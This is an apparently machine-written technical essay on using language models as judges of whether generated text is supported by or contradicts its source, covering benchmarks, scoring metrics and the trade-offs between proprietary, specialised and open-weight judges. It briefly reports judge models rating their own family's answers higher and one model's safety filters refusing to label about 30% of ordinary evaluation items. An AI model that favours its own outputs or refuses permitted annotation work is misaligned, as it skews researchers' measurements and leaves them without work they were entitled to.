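# Language models as judges of whether a text contradicts its context: reliability, cost and open models

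## What the judge is asked, and how its answers are scored

A large language model can act as a judge, checking whether a generated text agrees with its source. The judge receives the text and its context (the document or passages the text should be based on) and returns a verdict. Developers want these verdicts because language models regularly add statements that their sources do not support, a fault researchers call hallucination, and because people cannot read everything the models write.

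Practitioners disagree about which model should do the judging. Some use the strongest proprietary model, available only through its owner's service. Others train a small model only for this check. Still others run a general open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. All of them cite accuracy figures, but those figures mean little unless readers know what question the judge had to answer.

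### Supported, contradicted or neither

Suppose the context is a short passage about a museum:

> The Harbour Museum opened in 1987. It holds about 4,000 paintings and closes on Mondays.

A model summarises it as follows:

> The Harbour Museum, which opened in 1978 and charges no admission, is closed on Mondays.

The sentence makes three claims. The passage supports the claim that the museum closes on Mondays. It contradicts the claim that the museum opened in 1978, because it gives the year as 1987. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim that admission is free, because it doesn't mention prices. A claim is unsupported if the context doesn't establish it, so the claims about the opening year and free admission are both unsupported. Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, but many unsupported claims don't contradict the context.

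These relations come from natural language inference, an older task in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes using the context as the premise and each claim in the text as a hypothesis. The order matters because a premise can entail a hypothesis without the hypothesis entailing the premise. Vectara, a company that sells software for building AI agents and makes its own judge, gives the example that "I visited Iowa" entails "I visited the United States", but not the reverse.

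The judge may use only the context as evidence, so a true claim can still be unsupported. The claim about the museum's admission is unsupported even if admission really is free. A true text can also contradict its context, as in Vectara's example, where the context is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the text is "The capital of France is Paris". Vectara's open judge scores this pair at 0.011 on a scale where 1 means full support, and a judge that accepted the text would be making a mistake. A text that repeated the error about Berlin would be supported, though false.

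Some claims are borderline. If the passage says a museum owns "about 4,000" paintings, the claim "The museum owns more than 4,000 paintings" might be compatible with it or might go beyond it. Few people would call the claim a contradiction, but a strict reader would call it unsupported.

### Why most benchmarks merge contradiction with missing support

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of labelled examples on which researchers test judges, mostly record only two labels, supported and unsupported, so a contradiction gets the same label as a claim that merely adds something to the context. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), for example, annotators labelled each sentence of an answer "Supported", "Supplementary", "Contradicted" or "Not Mentioned". The researchers then mapped the first two labels to "faithful" and the last two to "unfaithful".

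The main reason is probably the task itself. Someone who asks for a summary of a document wants only what is in the document, so an invented detail is as much a failure as one that contradicts the document. Vectara, for instance, instructs the models in its public ranking not to infer anything or use their own knowledge when summarising. A second, practical reason is that a benchmark that pools several older collections, as LLM-AggreFact does with eleven, can use only the distinctions found in all of them.

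The merged label is a poor guide for someone who wants to catch only contradictions. A publisher, for example, might tolerate harmless background in a summary (the benchmark FaithBench has a category for such "benign" additions) but can never accept a reversed fact. Suppose a benchmark holds 100 unsupported claims, 75 of them additions and 25 contradictions. One judge rejects 71 additions and 9 contradictions, while another rejects 55 additions and all 25 contradictions. Both get the same merged score, 80 out of 100, but only the second is useful to the publisher.

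The remedy is to ask for separate labels. The judge in *EvidentialRAG* (2026) gives one yes-or-no label for unsupported assertions and another for contradicted ones, and two annotators labelled contradiction separately in an audit of 200 responses. The contradiction label still covers more than conflicts with the context, because it also includes conflicts with the benchmark's reference answer.

Changing the criterion can change the verdicts drastically. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of seven language-model judges with human labels on 900 answers, produced by three small open-weight models that each answered the same 300 questions. The only context was the short reference answer that came with each question. Under one criterion, an answer failed if it contained any claim that the reference did not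 establish. Under the other, it failed only if a claim contradicted the reference or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, was false. Both criteria give the same verdict on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference does not establish fails under the first criterion but passes under the second.

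Such answers were common. The human annotator, who worked under the second criterion, passed 147 of the 300 answers written by the model Mistral-7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of those 147 when prompted with the first criterion and 40 when prompted with the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 and 24, so two strong models applied much the same instruction very differently. The improvement was not due to a longer prompt. When Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a more structured version of the first prompt, agreement with the human labels did not detectably improve, and when they shortened the second prompt, agreement did not get worse.

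The 144 rejections counted as errors only because the goal was factual correctness. When a summary is checked against its source, rejecting a true detail that the source doesn't contain is correct, as Valjakka and colleagues note.

### From prompt to verdict

Judging starts with a prompt that sets the criterion, rules out other evidence and fixes the form of the answer. For example, in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn documents into a database of short facts and wrote a judge prompt for checking each fact against its source page. Under their prompt, paraphrase and direct inference are acceptable, but a fact supported only by outside knowledge counts as hallucinated.

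Other prompts define their labels more loosely. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), the judge must return 1 for "hallucinated/unsupported" and 0 for "grounded/correct", along with the exact words at fault. A correct statement that is missing from the evidence is both "unsupported" and "correct", so it could receive either label.

The judge is also given the context, which may be a whole document or, in retrieval-augmented generation, the passages that a search step fetched for the model to answer from. If the search missed the right passage, the judge will be right to mark even a correct answer as unsupported. Contexts can be long. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the median is 2,800 characters and the longest is 94,000.

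The developer then has to choose how much text the judge checks at a time. The judge can give one verdict on the whole text, or a model can first split the text into claims for the judge to check one by one. For the museum sentence, a single verdict of "unsupported" would be correct but not very informative. With a separate verdict on each of its three claims, an editor can see which words to fix.

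Splitting can also help the judge notice errors. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared a system that checks a text part by part with one of its component models, which read each text whole. On a set of news summaries, the system was right on 15 items that the single model got wrong. In eight of those, it was right because it checked the summary sentence by sentence and found one wrong detail. These counts are small, and Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but the explanation is plausible because an error is easy to miss when the rest of a summary is mostly right.

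Each claim must make sense alone after splitting, so "it closes on Mondays" has to become "the Harbour Museum closes on Mondays" before it goes to the judge. Noonan and colleagues have their judge flag database entries with unresolved pronouns for this reason. A careless split can also lose the connection between claims. "Attendance fell because the museum raised its prices" contains two events and a causal link, and a context may support both events without supporting the link.

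A general model can give its verdict as a label with a short reason. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), for example, the judge returns four fields: whether the context fully supports the answer, whether the answering model abstained, a 0-or-1 verdict and a reason. Specialised checkers and decision models (models that pick from a fixed set of answers, attach a probability and write no text) return a number, and the developer sets a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones.

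Where there are several verdicts, the last step is to combine them. One rule takes the strictest label, so that a single contradicted sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. Chen and colleagues use this rule and describe it as standard practice. The alternative is to report a proportion:

supported share = claims that the context supports ÷ all claims in the text

For the museum sentence, this share is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. The share is more lenient than the strict rule and loses different information, because it gives a wrong opening year and a wrong drug dose the same weight. A writer can also raise it by padding the text with safe claims.

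The strict rule fails a text if the judge rejects any of its claims, so the more claims a text has, the more likely it is to fail by mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, a text with ten supported claims would pass with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and wrongly fail about 40% of the time.

### Three uses for the verdict

One use of a judge is to block bad answers. The judge checks each answer before the user sees it, and if it rejects the answer, the system withholds it, tries again or calls in a person. Because the user is waiting, speed matters as well as accuracy. Vectara's platform automatically returns a judge's score with every query.

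A second use is to score models. A researcher runs the judge over many texts and reports a rate. Noonan and colleagues, for example, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to measure how often their system's answers were fully supported by the facts it had looked up. The rate rose from 48% to 55% after a further stage of training. A single verdict has little effect on such a rate, but an error that consistently favours one model over another can distort the comparison between them.

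The remaining use is to filter generated data. A developer has a model write thousands of examples, discards those that the judge rejects, and trains a new model on the rest. In a close variant, the developer keeps all the examples and uses the verdicts as labels. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* uses an open-weight model, Mistral-7B, to label answers as grounded or hallucinated, then uses the labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes another model's internal activity as input.

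In both arrangements, the judge's mistakes pass into whatever the developer trains. Chen and colleagues found that labels from a commercial model matched the human ones on 74.9% of their benchmark. The loss was modest in their test, where a detector trained on a judge's labels reached 70.1% accuracy, against 72.7% for the same detector trained on human labels.

### Scoring the judge

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels that people gave to the same claims. Annotators disagree about some of the claims, but researchers calculate the scores as if the labels were correct. The example below uses 100 invented verdicts.

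| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The keep rate is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, here 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, here 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The false-verification rate is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, here the remaining 40%. Which rate matters more depends on the use. A low keep rate is acceptable when filtering training data, because the generating model can easily write more examples, but a customer-service system that withholds one good answer in ten will annoy its users.

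Balanced accuracy is the mean of the keep rate and the catch rate, here (90% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 75%. Guessing scores 50%. Plain accuracy is higher, at 84%, because 80 of the 100 claims are supported. A judge that accepted every claim would have a plain accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, since it would catch no unsupported claims. Real collections can be even more lopsided. Hobbs and Hinson count 15,102 supported claims among the 16,371 in RAGTruth, the largest collection in LLM-AggreFact, so a judge that accepted every claim there would be right 92% of the time.

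Another common measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of items needing a flag that got one). The same verdicts can give different F1 scores, depending on which class the judge is meant to flag. In the table, precision and recall are both 72 ÷ 80 for supported claims, so F1 is 0.90, but both are 12 ÷ 20 for unsupported claims, so F1 is 0.60.

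Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to accuracy, precision and F1 for these reasons, and argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing a judge that will compare models. They make their argument using an older statistic, Youden's J, which is the keep rate plus the catch rate minus 1. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J) ÷ 2, so the two always rank judges in the same order.

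A little algebra shows why J matters. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims in a model's output. The judge rejects the unsupported claims it catches, plus the supported claims it fails to keep:

measured share = catch × u + (1 − keep) × (1 − u) = (1 − keep) + J × u

For the judge in the table, J is 0.5 and the measured share is 0.1 + 0.5u. A model whose true rate is 10% is measured at 15%, and one whose true rate is 40% is measured at 30%. The order is right, but the gap is halved. In general, the measured difference between two models is J times the true difference, so at J = 0 it disappears. This assumes that the judge keeps and catches at the same rates for both models, which may not hold if the judge favors one model's style.

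Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to its own overall proportions:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

In the table, observed agreement (p_o) is 0.84. The people and the judge each call 80% of claims supported, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Kappa would be 0 for a judge that accepted every claim and 1 for perfect agreement.

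Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81. GPT-5.4's kappa on the Mistral-7B answers was 0.02 under the first criterion and 0.62 under the second. Unlike balanced accuracy, kappa depends on the share of claims that are supported. If 95% of the claims in a collection were supported, the kappa of the judge in the table would fall to 0.29, even with the same 90% and 60% rates. Kappas from different collections are therefore hard to compare.

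### From entailment models to Vectara's leaderboard

The first automatic checkers were entailment models, trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled with the relations of natural language inference. Hobbs and Hinson list SummaC, which applied such models to summaries in 2022, among the early ones. In the same year, TRUE put datasets from several tasks under one protocol so that researchers could compare checkers example by example. Valjakka and colleagues tried an entailment model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and at the usual threshold it rejected 138 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had passed. They could adjust the threshold, but training had fixed the criterion. From 2023, researchers increasingly prompted general models such as GPT-4 for verdicts, using a criterion written in a few lines of text that anyone could change.

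The models being judged have improved a great deal since then, but they still hallucinate. Hobbs and Hinson checked Vectara's hallucination leaderboard on 22 October 2026 and found that the latest models of four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

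Vectara obtains these rates by asking each model to write short summaries of more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens (word fragments). The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that fail the check. Refusals do not count against a model, but Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, so readers can see when a low rate might be due to refusals of hard articles.

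The judge is HHEM, a specialised checker, rather than one of the large models. It scores each summary as a whole from 0 to 1, and a summary scoring below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Its open version is tiny by current standards, with about 0.1 billion parameters and weights listed at 439 megabytes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Vectara says this version processes a 2,000-token input in about a second and a half on an ordinary processor. The leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial successor that Vectara describes as more accurate.

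The published rates therefore include that judge's errors as well as the models'. On summaries from RAGTruth, Vectara gives the open version a balanced accuracy of 64.4% and a recall of 31.9%. If we take that recall as the catch rate, the keep rate is about 97%. With these figures, and with whole summaries in place of claims, the formula for the measured share would turn a true hallucination rate of 20% into a reported rate of about 9%, and a true rate of zero into 3%. HHEM-2.3 should do better and the leaderboard's articles are different, so nobody can use these numbers to correct the ranking. But a model with a reported rate of 6.5% could easily have a true rate well above that.

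## The case for the strongest proprietary model

Vectara's leaderboard uses a very small model as its judge, but many developers send each text, with its context, to the most capable proprietary model they can afford. They argue that checking a text takes careful reading. A judge has to find the right passage in a long document, work out who "he" or "the company" is, and notice that "the probe will return" is wrong when the source says it has returned. General models get better at reading with each generation, so on this view they should get better at judging too.

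The same developers, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), write in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that specialised checkers either accept only short contexts or can't do the reasoning that the check requires. They work at Google, which sells its own general models, but results from other groups also suggest that general models are catching up with trained detectors. In the 2024 RAGTruth study, prompted judges did worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. By 2026, Chen and colleagues found that a prompted judge often rivalled trained detectors, which they attributed to better models and a carefully written prompt.

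A prompted model also needs no training, so a developer can switch to a new one on the day it comes out. The owner of a specialised checker has to collect examples and train it again, and the training may not carry over to other material. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models on 5,000 pairs of correct and corrupted texts from their own benchmark, HaluCheck. Both improved on other HaluCheck items. On outside benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of AI agents at work.

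### FaithBench, a collection of hard cases

If careful reading is what matters, strong models should stand out on cases that simpler detectors get wrong. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built the *FaithBench* benchmark from such cases. They took summaries from Vectara's leaderboard, written by ten language models from eight families, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions. They ran five detectors on these summaries: two Google checkers, Vectara's HHEM, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as prompted judges. They kept the articles whose summaries divided the detectors most, with at least seven of the ten summaries disputed.

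Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect words in each summary and gave each passage one of three labels:

- "Unwanted" covers contradictions of the article and invented details that are neither in the article nor true.
- "Benign" covers additions that the article doesn't support but that a reader would accept, such as naming France when the article mentions only Paris.
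- "Questionable" covers cases on which reasonable people differ.

A summary with no marked words counts as consistent. The first release had 66 articles, and the later version has 75, with ten summaries each.

Bao and colleagues counted both unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. On that basis, no detector did much better than guessing, which would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest, at 57.7%. GPT-4o reached 56.3%, and the best specialised checker, a commercial version of HHEM, reached 55.7%.

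These figures are weak evidence of everyday accuracy. FaithBench used disagreement among five detectors to select its summaries, which guaranteed errors by those detectors, because at least one must be wrong when they disagree. Its articles are also short, with half of them between 106 and 380 words, so FaithBench can't show whether large models have an advantage on long documents.

### GPT-4o against the specialised checkers

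Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They tested seven specialised checkers and six prompted models on FaithBench and three other sets of labelled summaries. AggreFact contains summaries by models older than ChatGPT, RAGTruth has summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and TofuEval has summaries of meetings. The researchers left out FaithBench's benign and questionable summaries, so the judges only had to tell unwanted summaries from consistent ones.

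The prompted models used three prompts, two of which covered whole summaries. In the first, published by Luo and colleagues in 2023, the model reasons step by step before giving its verdict. In the second, from Jacovi and colleagues' FACTS Grounding benchmark, the model labels each sentence, gives a reason and quotes the evidence. For the third, from the RAGAS toolkit, Llama-3.3-70B first split each summary into claims, and the judge then checked the list. The specialised checkers also judged both whole summaries and separate claims.

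The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four datasets, using the better of the two prompts for whole summaries. The last column gives the FaithBench result for whole summaries with the same prompt.

| Judge | Kind | Whole summaries | Separate claims | FaithBench only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 77.4 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
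| o3-mini (high reasoning) | proprietary | 76.2 | 72.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | open-weight | 75.3 | 70.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open-weight | 74.4 | 72.3 | 66.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7B | specialised | 73.5 | 71.2 | 55.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 0.1B | specialised | 65.8 | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | open-weight | 65.7 | 65.4 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open-weight | 58.6 | 67.8 | 60.9 |

The two proprietary models rank highest, and within each open family the large version beats the small one by a wide margin, as one would expect if judging improves with general ability. But GPT-4o is only about two points ahead of Qwen-2.5-72B and four ahead of Bespoke-MiniCheck, which has just 7 billion parameters. On macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes, GPT-4o's lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck shrinks to about one point (71.9 against 70.8). The prompted models also had a slight advantage,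 because the table reports their results with whichever of two prompts scored better on the test data itself.

GPT-4o was less sensitive to the choice of prompt than Qwen-2.5-72B, its closest open rival. GPT-4o averaged 76.6% with the FACTS prompt and 77.4% with the other, while Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 67.4% and 75.3%. Qwen's 7.9-point gap was twice GPT-4o's lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck. GPT-4o was therefore less risky for a developer who had no labelled examples for choosing a prompt.

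All the larger models did better on whole summaries than on separate claims, which seems to conflict with Hobbs and Hinson's finding that checking a text part by part helps. One likely reason is that wrong rejections add up over many claims. Splitting the summaries may also have removed context that a claim needed. The FACTS prompt avoids some of this because the judge checks the sentences one at a time but still sees the whole summary.

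On FaithBench, the best result without extra help was only 68.8%, from o3-mini with the FACTS prompt. Most specialised checkers scored close to chance on whole summaries. HHEM's score rose to 66.7% when it judged claims separately, so its poor result on whole summaries was partly due to judging each summary all at once.

### What annotated examples add

Tamber and colleagues then gave the judge more information, using a method called FaithJudge. When the judge assesses a summary, the prompt includes the other nine summaries of the same article, along with their labels, the words that annotators marked and the related passages in the article. With FaithJudge, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. It rejected 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (a catch rate of 81%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (a keep rate of 87%).

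The examples probably help because language models often make mistakes about the same sentence of an article, so an error marked in one summary helps the judge find errors in the others. As Tamber and colleagues added examples, the judge caught more hallucinated summaries and wrongly rejected only slightly more good ones. On RAGTruth, the method also raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 75.1% under the FACTS prompt to 85.1% for short business descriptions written from structured data, and from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions.

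Much of the gain comes from the human labels rather than the model. With annotated examples, the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B reached 77.5% on FaithBench, almost nine points above o3-mini's best result without such examples. Given the same labels, o3-mini still did better than Llama.

FaithJudge requires several summaries of the same article that people have already labelled, which seriously limits its practical use. A company checking answers about a customer's new contract has no such labels, and neither does a developer filtering newly generated data. The method suits a leaderboard, where the articles stay the same and only the models change.

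FaithJudge ranked models considerably better than the existing HHEM leaderboard did. Tamber and colleagues compared both with a ranking of FaithBench's ten models by the number of summaries in which people had marked a hallucination of any kind. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order from the human ranking, and HHEM put 16. The comparison gives FaithJudge some advantage, since its judge had seen human labels for the same articles.

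A better ranking doesn't show how often a model hallucinates. In a further test with annotated examples, three models each judged the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 29 (6%) as hallucinated, o3-mini itself 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick 94 (18%). All three judges nevertheless ranked Llama 4 Maverick last among the three models.

### Three judges, and what they cost

FACTS Grounding uses several judges to account for differences between them. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. In its first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer. A judge passed an answer only if it found no unsupported claims, and a model's score was the average of its pass rates from the three judges. The judges also checked whether each answer addressed the request, because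 a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. An answer failed this check only if all three judges failed it.

Jacovi and colleagues wanted three judges because models tend to favour their own writing. The judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. A single judge would therefore have given its own company's models a small advantage.

A strong model can be almost useless as a judge if its prompt doesn't make it check the answer closely. The prompt for each judge was chosen by testing seven on 402 answers that people had labelled. When GPT-4o had to call a whole answer accurate or inaccurate, it accepted 94% of the unsupported answers. When it had to label every sentence and quote its evidence, it accepted 32%, but it also wrongly rejected 17% of the good answers, up from 1%. Its balanced accuracy rose from about 53%, barely better than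 chance, to 75%.

Three judges cost roughly three times as much as one of similar price. Jacovi and colleagues consider the expense necessary when the models under test include some from the judges' own families, while Tamber and colleagues used one judge to save money. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that using Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges on 200 items cost about $150, so the researchers compared judges on only one model and one dataset. Gemini's safety filters also prevented it from labelling nearly 30% of the items, whereas Claude skipped only a handful.

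A defender of proprietary judges can reply that the largest model is often unnecessary. In that study, the much smaller GPT-5-mini agreed with Claude on 98.4% of items and with Gemini on 98.8%. The task was to decide whether answers were correct, which is usually easier than checking a long text against a document. But this reply also weakens the case for the strongest model, because there is little reason to pay for it if a cheap one gives the same verdicts.

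### Judges that change

The owner of a proprietary judge can alter or withdraw it, and nobody can then repeat the old measurements. Researchers may also replace a judge because a better one has appeared. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all three FACTS Grounding judges with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash after eleven months. On 320 newly labelled answers, the new judges had a macro-F1 of about 65 under a revised prompt, compared with 53 to 60 for the old judges under the old prompt.

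Replacing the judge meant that the new scores could not be compared directly with the old ones. The top score fell from 83.6% in the first version to 74.2% in the second, even though the prompts for the tested models stayed the same and the second version covered newer models. The most likely explanation is stricter judging. Researchers can limit such problems by specifying a dated version of the judge, as Cheng and colleagues did for GPT-5, and by saving old answers so that a new judge can score them again. A dated version prevents silent changes, but researchers can no longer use it once its owner withdraws it.

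Another objection concerns probabilities, and the tests by Cheng and colleagues also bear on it. A general model computes a probability for each possible next token, but owners don't always reveal these, so users often get only a label, without the adjustable threshold a specialised checker would give them. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), by contrast, describes a decision model whose probabilities were off by 7 to 12 percentage points on average on two sets of labelled claims and summaries.

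One reply is that the prompt can serve as a crude threshold. The accuracy, precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues published are enough to work out each judge's keep and catch rates:

| Judge and prompt | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old prompt | 93% | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 73% | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 83% | 49% | 66% |
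| GPT-4o, old prompt | 88% | 29% | 59% |

A small change to the prompt made GPT-5 far stricter. Rewording the prompt is a coarse way to control strictness, however, because nobody can predict how much a new wording will change the rates. The table also shows that GPT-5 catches many more unsupported answers than Gemini 2.5 Flash and rejects more good ones, although the two models have almost the same macro-F1.

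Another way to get a graded answer is to ask the model several times and count the verdicts. Cheng and colleagues average three gradings per answer in another part of their suite, which tests knowledge without a context. Repeated grading gives a rough score with any model, but each repetition adds to the cost.

### Do newer models settle the matter?

Tamber and colleagues compared specialised checkers with general models from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger general models have appeared since. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, sets a harder task, in which judges must find and describe every error in a summary. If a summary gives two astronauts the same age and the article doesn't, for example, the judge has to say whose age is wrong.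 This study also tests models from 2024, so it doesn't show how the newer ones perform.

The benchmark has 1,405 summaries, 284 of them free of errors. It builds on an existing dataset with written explanations of errors. A language model suggested errors that the annotators had missed, and after people reviewed the suggestions, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. GPT-4o scored each judge by matching the judge's list of errors with the human list. When people checked these matches, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92.

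The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.67 when it reasoned step by step. It found about two thirds of the errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were not real. GPT-4o scored 0.59, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.57 and the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B 0.56. The errors judges missed most often were true statements that weren't in the article.

The researchers also compared prompts. Asking the judges to list all errors, then rejecting any summary with at least one, gave a higher F1 than asking for a yes or no directly. Asked directly, the judges raised fewer false alarms but missed many more bad summaries. Splitting the summary into separate facts first gave an average F1 of 0.55, against 0.60 for reasoning about the whole summary, in line with what Tamber and colleagues found.

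More recent models show encouraging results in law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents that had to look up court opinions and check citations. GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquotes and misrepresented content, while weaker models found about half. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), judges only had to mark legal claims as supported, refuted or not found. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time, and the open-weight models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 were close behind, at 95% and 94%. The judges were worse at spotting missing support than contradiction.

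HaluCheck, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, gives a less favourable picture. It covers 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and has two main parts. In the text part, the judge must spot false statements in short factual passages using only its own knowledge. Only the agent part resembles the check discussed here. Its items are logs of AI agents, with the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its calls to outside tools and their results. The researchers had language models corrupt one step of a real log and adjust the later steps to match. In one case, a database returned the author number 5 and the altered log gave it as 8.

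The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models in per cent. An answer of "uncertain" earns half a point, and guessing would score about 50.

| Judge | Facts without context, English | Agent logs, English | Agent logs, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 72.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5 | 70.6 | 45.6 |
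| Qwen3-235B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 66.6 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 52.8 | 49.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, by 21 points when the task requires factual knowledge, but by less than 2 when it requires comparing parts of the same English log. Size also makes little difference on the English logs, which weakens the case for the strongest model. Qwen3-235B has almost thirty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and leads it by under 4 points. On the Chinese logs, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model well above chance.

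Some of the apparent errors may come from flaws in the test. The researchers inspected samples by hand and found the planted agent errors valid in 92% of English cases and 84% of Chinese ones, so even a perfect judge would lose some points. The logs are also unlike ordinary summaries, so a model that does poorly on them may still do well on news articles.

HaluCheck also shows why letting a model answer "uncertain" is a poor substitute for a probability. GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" 92% of the time on English descriptions of invented people and places, but only 0.65% of the time on the English agent logs, where more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

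## The case for small models trained only for this check

A judge that answers only "supported" or "unsupported" doesn't need to write well, and it needs little knowledge of the world because the context is the only evidence it may use. Supporters of specialised checkers conclude that most of a general model's size is wasted on this job, and that a small model trained on good examples can match it at a fraction of the price.

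Price matters because checking a text takes many model calls. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced an influential specialised checker, gives the example of short model-written biographies. Each has 110 to 150 words but contains 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

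### Training on documents with a missing fact

A small model needs thousands of labelled examples, and few suitable ones existed in 2024. Tang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an interview about airlines. According to a model's summary, some airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. To notice the error, a judge has to both check a fact that the summary only implies and connect remarks by two speakers.

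Older entailment datasets contain few cases like this. People can label such errors in real model output, but the work is slow, and researchers mostly keep the resulting datasets for testing. A strong model could label more texts, but realistic texts are also scarce. For one test dataset, experts supplied even the questions put to the models.

Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 invent the examples. One of their methods starts from a claim. In an example from Wikipedia, the claim was that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. The method has five steps:

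1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, such as the number of people and the capacity of the stadium.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other says that a renovation doubled this.
3. GPT-4 works all the sentences into a short news article without stating the conclusions. This article supports the claim.
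4. GPT-4 writes another article with one sentence left out. Without the renovation, nothing establishes a capacity of 3,000, so this article doesn't support the claim.
5. GPT-3.5 recombines the facts into shorter claims, and the researchers pair these with the articles. The article without the renovation still supports the claim about 5,000 people, but not the claim about the capacity.

The same claim therefore appears with both labels, paired with documents that differ in little more than one fact. A model can't label these pairs correctly by looking for shared words. But leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the fact, because the rest of the article may still imply it. The researchers used GPT-4 to check for this and discarded the 53% of altered articles that still supported the claim.

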